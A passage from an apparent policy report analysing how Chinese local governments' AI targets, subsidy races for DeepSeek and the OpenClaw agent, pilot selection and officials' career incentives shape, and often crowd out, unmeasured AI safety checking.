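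Chongqing's figures show the same difficulty locally. In December 2025 the city promised a rate of over 70 per cent within about a year. Its longer plan, published the following July, has a dash in place of a 2025 figure for this indicator. Under that plan, the city still had to set up a system for monitoring key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far Chongqing had to go or whether it is on course. It is also unclear who will supply the data. Unless the national system collects its own, the departments promoting AI will probably report on their own success.

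A vaguely defined AI adoption rate puts less pressure on a mayor than a growth target does, because superiors cannot rank cities by a number that each city calculates differently. Officials could also easily meet such a target without much useful deployment, for example by counting every employee who owns a recent phone as an AI user.

### Plans, scorecards and state firms

No published scorecard is known to award local leaders points for AI use. The State Council's document tells regions to suit local conditions and achieve "tangible results", but has no clause on assessing officials. Baotou's plan assigns each task to named departments and promises subsidies in time, but does not mention leaders' evaluations. Chongqing's 2026 plan promises a better "evaluation system" and a mid-term review, but does not state that either will affect officials' careers.

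This is only moderate evidence that officials are not scored on AI. Chongqing published only an abridged version of its 2025 plan, and local governments seldom publish complete scorecards. The Hubei scorecards that Wang obtained date from 2014 to 2016, long before AI Plus. A county could be scoring its townships on AI now without outsiders knowing.

Chinese plans divide their indicators into "expected" ones, which governments hope to reach largely through the market, and "binding" ones, for which governments are answerable. Chongqing lists its 90 per cent target as expected, and a note under the table describes all the indicators as guidance and policy reference.

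When Chongqing assesses a state-owned firm's performance, its 2025 plan lets the firm count AI spending booked as research as part of its profit. A manager can therefore spend money on AI without lowering the firm's profit in the assessment. The clause rewards this spending whether or not the resulting system works or is safe.

AI can also affect a local leader's evaluation through the economy. Hunan aims for an AI industry worth more than 120 billion yuan by 2027, and Jiemian News's *成都：到2027年实现人工智能核心产业规模突破2600亿元、增速超30％* (2026) reports that Chengdu aims for more than 260 billion by the same year. AI companies' output adds to GDP and tax revenue, which many places still count in officials' evaluations, so it could matter more to a mayor than the rate of AI use.

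Some of the targets are also easy to show to a superior in an annual report, whether or not they carry points. Hubei promises 100 model AI agents and 500 "high-value" uses by 2028. Jiangsu plans for every industrial firm above the official size threshold to undergo an "AI + manufacturing" diagnosis by 2027, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026). People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counted more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the provinces' latest five-year outlines. The same article quotes a planning official warning provinces against "disorderly competition and blind expansion", which suggests that Beijing expects some of them to overdo it.

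### What leaders answer for in cybersecurity

Local leaders have been personally responsible for cybersecurity since before the AI boom. In 2017 the Party's General Office issued rules on responsibility for cybersecurity, which the Party made public in 2021. The rules make Party committees mainly responsible for cybersecurity in their own territory or department. Within each committee, the top leader has first responsibility, and the leader in charge of cybersecurity has direct responsibility.

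The rules require superiors to trace blame upwards, as far as the top leader if necessary, after certain events. These include a large leak of personal information, an attack that takes down a prefecture-level government's website for more than six hours because nobody dealt with it, failing to handle an attack on critical infrastructure that then disrupts daily life, and concealing an incident. Party committees must also assess cybersecurity work and send the results to the department that manages cadres, for use in leaders' overall evaluations. On paper, cybersecurity is more firmly tied to a leader's career than AI adoption is.

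The rules do not mention AI, however, and they fit some AI failures better than others. If a county's AI agent leaked residents' welfare records, the rules could clearly apply. They probably would not cover the Wuhan taxi outage, because the police blamed a system failure, not an attack. They would almost certainly not cover a fine upheld on the basis of a regulation the AI invented, unless superiors stretched the catch-all clause for other serious harm. The listed triggers are also all failures that have already happened, so a Party secretary can learn from them which disasters bring punishment but not how much testing is enough.

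### How exact the AI safety duties are

The AI plans contain precise safety duties, but most concern the content that models generate. Chongqing's 2026 plan has thirteen indicators, and the only two that the city marks as binding fall under safety. Illegal content may make up no more than 5 per cent of training data, and at least 90 per cent of what models generate must pass a content check. Both thresholds already appear in the national technical standard that companies follow for filing, so they add little to what Beijing requires. Neither covers accidents, breakdowns or wrongful decisions.

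The wording on those harms is general. The State Council wants better risk assessment, monitoring and emergency response, but sets no numbers or dates. The central guidelines of October 2026 on "new quality productive forces", the Party's phrase for growth driven by technology, order the full implementation of AI Plus and then call for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to Economic Information Daily's *“人工智能+”行动全面实施 智能经济打开增长新空间* (2026). Chongqing's 2026 plan is more detailed. It includes strict entry rules for high-risk uses, test environments for agents and an emergency cut-off, but sets no dates or quantities for the safety work. It also proposes observation periods for new technologies before full supervision applies.

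Baotou's safety paragraph suggests that some of this wording receives little thought. Most of it matches Chongqing's paragraph of five months earlier nearly word for word, including the sentences on data leaks, privacy and AI-generated content. Both cities may have borrowed from a common text. Baotou, a steel city planning to use AI in blast furnaces, has almost the same safety duties as Chongqing, a metropolis of more than 30 million people that is building driverless cars and drones.

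Many of the safety measures in the plans are themselves uses of AI. Hubei plans to use AI to monitor gas and water pipes, and Baotou plans to use it to warn of danger in coal mines and chemical plants. These systems could save lives, but they also count as AI adoption. An official can therefore report progress on safety by installing another AI system, without anyone having to check how often it misses a leak.

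Some local governments already accept binding rules on AI, so a refusal to bind themselves does not explain the lack of numbers on safety. Ningxia and Chongqing have a binding rule that new computing centres must take at least 80 per cent of their power from renewable sources, according to People's Daily. This rule is simple to enforce because electricity is easy to meter. Safe operation is harder to measure, but governments could count some parts of it, such as how many systems an outside body has tested before use. Chongqing plans to have 30 "future hospitals" built around AI by 2030, along with 50 such schools and 15 such care homes, but has published no figure for how many of their systems must be tested.

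## Races between localities to deploy AI

Beijing's AI targets leave local governments to decide which systems to buy, whom to subsidise and how fast to move. Since early 2025, many have made the same choices within weeks of one another. They put the DeepSeek language model into government offices, offered money to people and companies using an AI agent called OpenClaw, and competed for computing centres.

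Cities that act on AI at about the same time may be racing, but they may also be reacting separately to the same news. In a race, a city moves sooner or offers more because another city has, and dates alone cannot show this. Better evidence would be later offers that outbid earlier ones, or officials skipping security checks for fear of coming last.

### DeepSeek in government offices

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek, according to a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome 2025). Thome does not explain what counted as full deployment. If all 72 were provinces or prefecture-level cities, about one in five had deployed it within two months. By contrast, Luo and colleagues found that a typical central policy after 2013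 took three years to reach a little under thirty prefectures. The comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, because a city can install free software much faster than it can reform its hospitals.

Beijing's city government launched an "AI civil servant" on 4 March to answer questions from people registering a business, day and night. Nanchang branded its project "DeepSeek + government affairs." Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, started with a chatbot, the city's complaints hotline and a system for dispatching emergency services. An official there told a press conference that the dispatch system could help save lives by recommending first-aid measures.

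Wrong first-aid advice could also kill people, which makes Guiyang's system the riskiest of these uses, and Thome mentions no testing of it. Shenzhen told the public that it had tested the model rigorously and would keep a professional team on call around the clock. But R1 was only weeks old when Shenzhen began training its staff in February, so the tests cannot have lasted long. The only evidence for them is the city's own statement.

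Late that month, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences advised governments to check whether they needed and could afford AI services, to strengthen data protection and to set up strict oversight. Shenzhen and Nanchang had already deployed such services. Thome knew of no widespread outages or failures in them by late March. This is some reassurance about crashes, but less about wrong answers, because hotline callers may never recognise them.

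Enthusiasm for DeepSeek faded within a year. In Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*, an official in an eastern province recalled that her government had pushed its adoption frantically. By March 2026 her colleagues mostly used Doubao, a model from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, which they found better suited to their daily work. Any checks they had run on DeepSeek no longer covered the system they were using.

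### Subsidies for OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, appeared in November 2025. It operates the user's computer, so it can book flights, sort email and continue long tasks while the user is away. Chinese users nicknamed it "the lobster" after its logo. Baptista's *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* described a set-up session in Shenzhen, hosted by the technology company Tencent, that drew children and retirees as well as developers.

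Longgang, a Shenzhen district with its own AI and robotics bureau, published draft subsidies on Saturday 7 March 2026. Wuxi's high-tech zone, in Jiangsu province, published similar ones two days later, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026). Hefei's high-tech zone, in Anhui, and Changshu, a county-level city in Jiangsu, did so at about the same time. Shanghai ran a developer competition.

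| Place | Draft published | Measures | Largest sums | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang | 7 March | 10 | 10 million yuan in equity investment, grants of up to 4 million | no cybersecurity clause |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 9 March | 12 | 5 million yuan | cloud platforms must block sensitive data directories |
| Hefei high-tech zone | by 9 March | 15 | 10 million yuan | not reported |
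| Changshu | by mid-March | 13 | not reported | not reported |

The Longgang District government's draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, would subsidise many of the costs of a small software company. "Lobster service zones" would install OpenClaw free of charge. A company that bought or built an OpenClaw system could reclaim up to 40 per cent of the cost, capped at 2 million yuan a year. The district would also pay 30 per cent of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device sold with the agent ready to run. "OPC" stands for one-person company, a business that one founder runs with AI agents in place of staff. Founders would get up to two months of free lodging, discounted offices for up to 18 months and three months of free computing.

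Wuxi focused more on factories. *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) lists up to 5 million yuan for advances such as robots and automated inspection, 500,000 yuan for approved industrial models, and up to three years of rent-free offices for one-person companies.

Wuxi's officials probably started their draft before they saw Longgang's, because they are unlikely to have written twelve measures over the one weekend between the two. Later offers did not clearly outbid earlier ones. Wuxi's headline figure is half of Longgang's, but Longgang's 10 million yuan is an investment in return for a stake in the company, and its largest grants are smaller than Wuxi's.

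The OpenClaw boom behind the subsidies was short. *China's OpenClaw boom*, by China Policy, says that Chinese users reportedly outnumbered American ones in March. By 1 September the United States had more copies running, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026). *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (ifeng, 2026) reports that Tencent will close QClaw, its easy-to-install version for ordinary users, on 24 December. It adds that tasks often failed when a web page or document changed its format, and that many users spent longer fixing the agent than the work would have taken them. Longgang's draft was to run for three years. If the district adopted it unchanged, it will still be subsidizing OpenClaw in 2029, although several of the measures also cover similar agents.

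### Warnings from the centre and safeguards in Wuxi

An agent like OpenClaw needs wide access to a computer to be useful, and an attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access. Regulators and state media had already raised security concerns by the time Wuxi published its draft. On 10 March the national computer emergency response team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). Its alert warned that attackers who got in could easily take full control of the system, and that careless installation had already caused serious security problems (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*).

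Central authorities sent notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). On 22 March the emergency response centre and an industry association published guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, notes that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet. An official quoted in the South China Morning Post promised that such agents would be managed by "least privilege, proactive defence and continuous auditing." Least privilege means that an agent gets access only to what its task requires.

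Longgang kept promoting OpenClaw after the alert. Four days later, on 14 March, the district held an OpenClaw conference with the AI company Moonshot, whose engineers installed the software free for attendees. Moonshot had its own version, one of several that ran on Chinese language models and so kept users' data in China or on their own computers. This addresses one of Beijing's worries, that data will leak abroad, but does not by itself prevent an attacker from taking over the agent.

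None of Longgang's ten measures makes the money conditional on a security check. The district would open public data on transport, health care and city management to developers, and the only protection for the people in it is a promise to remove identifying details. Longgang would also reward model projects each year based on technical innovation, marketing, results and potential for growth, but not security. OpenClaw projects in government services could win these awards. Days after the measures came out, news broke that agencies elsewhere had to keep the program off their office computers.

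Wuxi's draft shows that local officials could write security into a subsidy scheme without losing time. It requires cloud platforms that provide OpenClaw to ban it from directories of sensitive data. It also says the zone would explore setting up a centre to advise on matters such as sending data abroad, which commits the zone to very little. The zone published the draft a day before the national alert, so it was not reacting to the alert. The ban would limit what a hijacked agent could read, but it covers only one of the weaknesses in the later warnings and would not apply to people who install OpenClaw on their own computers.

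The drafts are mixed evidence that competition crowds out safety. Longgang published first, and its draft had no security clause, but Wuxi's draft, published within two days, had one. Both were only drafts, and only inspections of the cloud platforms would show whether Wuxi's ban worked.

The central government was not consistent either. While one agency issued warnings, a state-backed computing platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens (the units of text that language models process) for two weeks. China Policy concluded that Beijing had no unified policy and was tacitly letting localities experiment. A district official could reasonably have read the warnings as advice on installing the program rather than an order to stop promoting it.

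### Computing centres

Local governments moved more slowly on computing centres, but the sums were far larger. In February 2022 the central government adopted a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to coordinate investment in energy and data centres. Developers announced more than 500 new data centres over the next two years and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. The developers included a manufacturer of the flavouring MSG and a textile company. Thome, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported in March 2025 that many of the centres were unused.

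Building continued, and *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which some major cities have lost new projects to towns and counties. In July 2026 authorities in Dongguan, a city in Guangdong, announced a plan to invest 100 billion yuan in a computing park on a barren island at Shatian, a small coastal town. Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan centre. Jiashan officials boast that it will process data faster than traditional supercomputers in the United States.

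This looks more like a race than the OpenClaw drafts do, because servers that a company puts in Jiashan will not go to a neighbouring county. An investor can use one local government's offer to seek a better one from another, so each has a reason to offer cheaper land or power. It also fits Luo and colleagues' finding that centrally promoted industries suit local conditions less well. They give the example of data centres, which cost more to run without a cool climate and reliable electricity. Shatian is on the subtropical coast, though it is also close to the companies of Shenzhen and Guangzhou. In a later summary of their research, Luo and colleagues estimate that such mismatches cost China 400 billion yuan a year in lost output.

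It is hard to establish how badly China has overbuilt. Thome gives no usage rate, and the report of empty centres is more than a year and a half old. Demand for computing has grown since then, so some of the idle centres may have found customers.

An idle computing centre is mostly a waste of money. The danger to the public is indirect, because a local government that owns spare capacity has one more reason to encourage AI use quickly. Free computing is already a standard part of local offers. Longgang promised three months of it, and the Qianhai Authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*, a scheme in Shenzhen, bundles it with OpenClaw installation. It is not known whether idle capacity motivated either offer.

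### Why pilots look better than what follows

Chinese ministries usually try out a policy in a few places before they apply it nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such pilots between 1980 and 2020. The pilots lasted a little over two years on average, and about 54 per cent led to national policies. The National Development and Reform Commission instructs that pilot sites should be "fairly representative", since pilots are meant to show what would happen elsewhere.

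Wang and Yang found that in 80.7 per cent of pilots, the chosen places were richer on average than the others. They compared GDP per person a year before each pilot began, and for pilots in cities and counties they compared places within the same province. In about half of all pilots, the difference was too large to put down to chance.

Part of the reason is officials' careers. Wang and Yang estimated prefecture leaders' prospects of promotion from their age, rank and time in post, and found that the same prefecture joined more pilots when its leader had better prospects. Taking part in a successful pilot was associated with a 22.3 per cent higher probability of promotion, while taking part in a failed one was associated with no substantial increase. Ministries also gave a province 28.8 per cent more pilots when their new minister had once worked there. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half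 of the bias towards rich places to conflicting incentives of this kind within the government.

Local governments then spent extra to make their pilots succeed. Each additional pilot raised a county's spending in the relevant budget category by about 5 per cent, and by more where the leader had stronger career incentives. When the same policies became national, other places did not spend more. Ambitious leaders also wrote pilot plans that differed more from those of other places, which may have helped them stand out.

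Beijing did not fully account for any of this when deciding which pilot policies to extend nationwide. Wang and Yang show this using income from land sales, which rises when interest rates change in places with plenty of land that is easy to build on. Such a rise is luck and is unrelated to whether a policy works. Yet when a pilot county's land income doubled for this reason, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. Wang and Yang also estimate that a policy's effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller once it spread beyond the pilot sites.

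One of their examples is a reform that gave counties more control over their own finances. The first counties to try it were rich, and they grew faster afterwards. Poorer counties that tried it did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out if the government had applied the reform everywhere.

A more benign reason to choose strong sites is that capable local governments are better at adjusting the details of a new policy, and others can learn from their experience. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026), a statistics paper that re-examines a farm insurance pilot, makes this point, and Wang and Yang had considered a similar one. If this were the main reason, complex pilots should favour rich places most, but pilots involving several ministries favoured them slightly less than simple ones did. This weakens the explanation but does not rule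 it out, because the number of ministries is a crude measure of how hard a policy is to run. The figures above come from the 2021 working paper. Wang and Yang's 2025 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* has the same three main findings, on the choice of sites, the extra effort and how Beijing interpreted the results.

The pilots Wang and Yang studied range from carbon trading to farm insurance, so any lesson for AI is an inference. But AI deployment could follow the same pattern. Shenzhen, one of China's richest cities, put a team on call around the clock when it introduced DeepSeek. A poor county that copies the system may not be able to pay for such a team. If the team caught the system's errors, Shenzhen's good record would mislead the county about how safe the system is without one. The same could happen with a driverless taxi pilot like Wuhan's if engineers watch the first cars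 more closely than later ones.

The 74 per cent figure measures economic growth, so it should not be applied to accidents. In one respect, AI pilots might even make the technology look more dangerous than it is, because the first places to use a system get its earliest version, and software often improves before it reaches everyone else.

### Why so many places moved at once

The most obvious alternative explanation to a race is that local governments were responding to signals from the central government. All the OpenClaw drafts that Baptista covered came under the heading of AI Plus, and they appeared while the national legislature was in session and discussing one-person companies. This explains why local governments wanted an AI policy that spring, but not why they chose OpenClaw, which central agencies were warning people about. Officials can also attach the AI Plus label to almost anything.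 The explanation is compatible with career incentives, since a signal from Beijing matters more to officials whose superiors reward them for following it.

Companies' sales efforts explain the choice of OpenClaw much better. The big Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation, and Tencent, Huawei and Moonshot were among the companies that released their own versions in the weeks around the drafts. Moonshot provided the engineers for Longgang's conference. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the supplier of a government version, nicknamed "Government Lobster", said that departments across the country were seeking its AI "digital employees". The supplier had a commercial interest in claiming this demand, but its product was certainly available.

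Worry about unemployment also plays a role in the support for one-person companies, according to Nikkei Asia, and the subsidies are consistent with this. Wuxi offered first-time entrepreneurs a living subsidy of up to 120,000 yuan, and Longgang offered graduates up to 100,000 yuan to move there. In July, Jiangsu, Wuxi's province, followed with its own measures, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026). However, each one-person company creates few jobs, and unemployment does not explain why a city would install DeepSeek to draft its documents.

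Many local governments have also lost income as land sales have fallen, and they need new companies to tax. This could explain why towns and counties bid for data centres. It explains the OpenClaw drafts less well, because the schemes cost money immediately and tiny companies pay little tax. Longgang, Wuxi and Hefei are also prosperous technology centres, so they are unlikely to be the places that most need revenue.

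Enthusiasm explains why people queued to have OpenClaw installed. It explains the subsidies less well, because people who were already queuing did not need to be paid, although officials may have shared the enthusiasm.

The best evidence that officials feel they are in a race comes from the eastern official who spoke to Nikkei Asia. She thought many of these policies were just following the trend, and that officials had to talk about AI constantly, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind." Her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was preparing its own OpenClaw policies. She admitted that her whole province had little industrial basis for AI, so adding more uses of it was the only realistic option. She is only one anonymous source, but none of the other explanations would account for her worry about appearing to lag behind.

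### Copying and careers

Luo and colleagues found that officials avoid their rivals' policies, which seems to conflict with the speed of the OpenClaw drafts. But the effect was slight, and central backing weakens it. By calling their schemes AI Plus, Wuxi and Hefei could do much the same as Longgang and still report that they were following the State Council.

Wuxi and Hefei are also in different provinces from Longgang, so their officials do not usually compete for the same posts. Luo and colleagues studied prefecture leaders, but three of the four drafts came from a district and two high-tech zones. A better test would compare Longgang with Shenzhen's other districts. Qianhai, another authority in Shenzhen, was also willing to promote OpenClaw, but it and Longgang were both working under a city plan to attract one-person companies, and either could have been acting on that plan.

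The drafts also differ, with Wuxi adding robots, factory inspection and the limits on sensitive data. Wang and Yang found that ambitious officials try to make their pilots distinctive, and adding a security clause is one way to do that. If officials use security clauses this way, competition between them could produce more safeguards, provided that their superiors notice them.

None of this research directly tests whether officials who expect promotion deploy AI sooner. Wang and Yang's data, like those of Luo and colleagues, end in 2020, and Cheng and Lim did not measure the link they proposed. Researchers could use Wang and Yang's estimates of leaders' promotion prospects to check whether leaders of the 72 governments that installed DeepSeek by March 2025 had better prospects than leaders of those that waited.

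## Why unmeasured safety work is neglected

Writing a safeguard into a subsidy scheme, as Wuxi did, takes little time, but checking that the cloud platforms obey it takes much more. An official who spends a week checking has a week less for attracting companies and opening new services. Superiors can easily count companies and services, but they will rarely learn how well the official checked. Economists call this the multitasking problem, in which strong rewards for measured duties draw effort away from unmeasured ones.

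### A model with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment. One example it uses is a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In a simple version of the model, an official spends t₁ hours launching AI services, which superiors can measure, and t₂ hours checking them, which superiors cannot. Both tasks use up the same energy, so the cost to the official depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂), and each extra hour eventually costs more than the last. The official receives a fixed salary plus a reward of α for each hour of launching. One more hour of either task costs the same, C′(t₁ + t₂), so an official who does both must satisfy two conditions:

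Launching: α = C′(t₁ + t₂)

Checking: 0 = C′(t₁ + t₂)

Both can hold only if α is zero, because with any positive reward the official spends every hour on launching. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to a point without extra pay, so the official still does some work without a reward. Up to that point the official doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow a superior's wishes.

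Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a superior should pay a flat salary when the unmeasured task is essential. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. A builder who hurried to earn the bonus would skimp on care and attention to detail, which are hard to specify in a contract.

### A mayor with 100 hours

In practice, some officials still do unmeasured work because they take pride in doing it well or worry about residents. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this in a more general version of the model.

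Suppose a mayor has 100 hours of staff time a month for AI. The province awards w points for each hour of launching and none for checking. The mayor cares about checking anyway. The first hour is worth 60 points to the mayor, and each further hour is worth one point less, because the worst faults tend to turn up early. After S hours of checking, the next hour is worth 60 − S, and the mayor stops when launching pays as well:

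60 − S = w

If each launch takes two hours, the results are as follows.

| Points per hour of launching | Hours launching | Hours checking | Services launched | Checking per service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 80 minutes |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 30 minutes |
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 50 | none |

Doubling the reward from 20 to 40 points halves the total hours of checking. Checking per service falls by more than half, because there are also more services. The mayor cares about safety as much as before, so a more conscientious mayor would help only up to a point.

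The model also gives the best reward for launches. If the superior can measure launching exactly, it is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are what one more hour of launching and one more hour of checking are worth to the superior. The fraction is the number of hours of checking lost for each extra hour of launching. For the mayor it is one, because the mayor's total is fixed at 100 hours. If the next hour of launching is worth 50 points to the province and the next hour of checking is worth 30, the best reward is 20 points. If checking is worth more than launching, the best reward is negative, and the province should discourage launches.

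The fraction can also be negative, meaning that one task makes the other easier. If engineers find a system's faults while installing it, rewarding launches will produce more checking. They may find a fault that crashes a chatbot on its first day, but they are less likely to find faults that appear only after months of use.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a superior who cannot measure some of the work, such as safety checking, can restrict the rewarded activity directly or give the hard-to-measure work to a different person. Chinese cities often instead make the same leaders responsible for both promoting and supervising AI.

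Nobody outside the system knows the value of w for AI, since no published scorecard awards points for it. Pollution control gives a better idea of how much officials respond to what is measured, because Beijing changed how it measured performance there on known dates.

### When sulphur dioxide began to count

In late 2005 the central government made cutting sulphur dioxide, a pollutant from burning coal, the main criterion for evaluating prefecture mayors and Party secretaries. *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) compared cities that faced stricter sulphur goals with other cities before and after the change. Emissions and economic growth both fell significantly in the cities with stricter goals. Officials there were willing to give up some growth to meet the new goal.

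Satellite data confirm that much of the reported fall in emissions was real, though officials could have falsified the figures. Stoerk (2018), in *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China*, used NASA data alongside the official figures and estimated that the policy cut air pollution by 11 per cent, as intended, although at first officials complied only in words.

Officials gave up something they valued once their superiors began to count pollution, which is encouraging for anyone who wants them to take AI safety seriously. But the target applied to a whole prefecture, so officials could meet it while cutting less in the countryside. For every 1 per cent reduction that a prefecture had to make, rural counties reduced emissions by 0.71 per cent less than urban ones, according to *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Illness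 was also more common in rural counties, and the researchers found no gain in output or jobs to make up for it.

Water rules had a similar gap. Regulators along the Yangtze concentrated on chemical oxygen demand (COD), a standard measure of organic pollution. Chen, Kahn and colleagues argue in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that this left officials with little reason to work on other, more harmful pollutants.

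Stricter supervision of one duty can even make officials neglect another. *Land Use Supervision and Environmental Pollution* finds that when Beijing set up bureaus to stop illegal land use, violations fell, but local officials relaxed their enforcement of pollution rules and cities became dirtier. The effect was strongest where officials had the most to gain from promotion. The paper's explanation is that officials had less land for new factories, so they made up the lost growth by going easier on existing ones. If the same thing happened with AI, a crackdown on data leaks could lead a city with ambitious AI targets to shorten its road tests of self-driving cars.

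### Upstream and downstream of a water monitor

Rivers allow a sharper test, because a monitoring station detects only the pollution that enters the water upstream. A factory a kilometre downstream can do as much harm as one a kilometre upstream, but its waste does not affect the station's reading.

The central government built its water-quality monitoring network in the 1990s and chose the sites mainly for the depth, speed and width of the water. In 2003 it set quality targets for the stations and began using the readings to evaluate officials. In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, He, Wang and Zhang (2020) compared factories on either side of 161 stations between 2000 and 2007. In polluting industries, factories just upstream of a station discharged 52 to 57 per cent less chemical oxygen demand (COD) than factories just downstream.

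This reduced the upstream factories' productivity, meaning their output from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials, by at least 24 per cent. They had bought more treatment equipment, which cleaned the water but did not add to output, and they ran for about 200 fewer hours a year.

Other results are hard to explain unless officials caused the gap. The gap was close to zero until 2002 and did not exist in clean industries. It affected only factories within about five kilometres upstream, since pollution from farther away mostly disperses before it reaches the station. Emissions of sulphur dioxide, which a river station cannot detect, were similar upstream and downstream. Upstream factories also paid higher discharge fees than downstream ones even though they polluted less.

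The gap was large where the prefecture's Party secretary was young enough to expect promotion, and small and statistically insignificant where the secretary was close to 57, the informal age limit. The dispute over promotion tournaments affects this result less than most, because He and colleagues measured what happened to factories and did not need to know who was promoted. Younger secretaries behaved as if the readings mattered to their careers, whether or not the readings actually affected promotion.

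Monitoring still did a lot of good. The average reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that stations that report automatically later cut wastewater from upstream counties by 22 per cent and reduced deaths from digestive disease. Making readings harder to falsify seems to help, as He and colleagues also found a larger gap around automatic stations.

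Even automatic stations miss some pollution. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes research on 147 of them between 2014 and 2019, which found that upstream factories timed their discharges for rainy days.

State-owned firms may also respond less to measurement. He and colleagues found no significant productivity loss among them, though the sample was small. Maurel and Pernet found that industries dominated by state firms responded 42 per cent less to the sulphur targets than other industries. Government offices and state firms run many local AI systems, and a city may find it harder to discipline its own hospital or transport company than a private one.

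The nearest equivalent to a water station in AI is a fixed test, such as Chongqing's binding check on what models generate. A city could work hard to pass the test while neglecting safety work that the test doesn't cover. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but the river results are a reason to look for it.

### Coal mines and the regulator's own interest

In the multitasking model, an official neglects safety checks because they earn no credit. A local government may also profit when nobody checks. The economists Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie studied this in coal mining, where mine owners paid officials in cash or shares to overlook dangerous methods.

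In March 1998 the central government handed the large state coal mines and their safety supervision to the provinces. It took back safety supervision in February 2001. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) found that local control was associated with higher death rates, and that the increase was larger where the responsible official was local and could presumably make secret deals more easily.

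Their earlier draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), describes the method in detail. It covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005 and the 71 vice-governors responsible for safety. While the provinces were in control, the death rate per million tons of coal was about twice as high under vice-governors born in the province as under others. There was no such difference before 1998 or after 2001.

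In the draft's model, a mine can use a safe method or a more profitable but dangerous one that needs the local government's permission. If the local government allows the dangerous method, it gains a bribe and its share of the tax on the extra coal, but it loses if an accident happens and the central government finds out. It has more reason to allow the dangerous method as its share of the tax rises.

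The evidence is limited because local control lasted only three years and the 1998 reform also let the mines keep their profits, which could have encouraged them to take risks even without bribery. But that would not easily explain why deaths rose so much more under local-born officials. If those officials also hid more deaths, the true difference would be larger.

Some of this applies to AI even if nobody pays a bribe. Cities tax AI companies, own shares in some of them and issue their permits, so a city can lose money by delaying a launch. The coal evidence also suggests that giving officials credit for safety may not be enough when whoever checks it gains from a quick approval. But mine explosions are easier to notice than most AI failures, and the dangers of mining were already well understood, whereas a city may approve an AI system without knowing it is faulty.

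### Which AI safety duties superiors can measure

If officials put more effort into work that is measured, they would probably start with the AI safety duties that are easiest to count. The order below, from easiest to hardest to count, is an inference from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, not a finding from a study of AI.

| Duty | What a superior could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
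| Patching servers | share of servers with current software, from an automatic scan | flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Logging incidents | number of entries and time taken to respond | incidents that staff never noticed or wrote down |
| Testing before launch | share of test questions answered correctly | questions that the public asks and the test does not |
| Human review | share of decisions with an official's signature | whether the official read the draft |
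| Preventing misuse | known cases | undetected cases |
| Limiting over-reliance by staff | share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch | how staff behave when nobody is testing them |
| Avoiding failures in rare cases | very little before a failure happens | most of the risk |

Patching is at the top because a superior can check it remotely, with little effort and without relying on anyone's report. Incident logs are also easy to count but harder to interpret. An office with no entries may be safe or may not be keeping the log, and an office that records everything will look worse than either.

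A perfect score for human review can mean very little. If an official has to approve 200 AI-drafted replies in an eight-hour day, each gets less than two and a half minutes, but the file will show that a human reviewed every one. The Quzhou newspaper's warning about "AI dependency" concerned this kind of problem. To test the review, a superior could plant false citations in the drafts and count how many get through, but many counties lack the staff and skill to do this.

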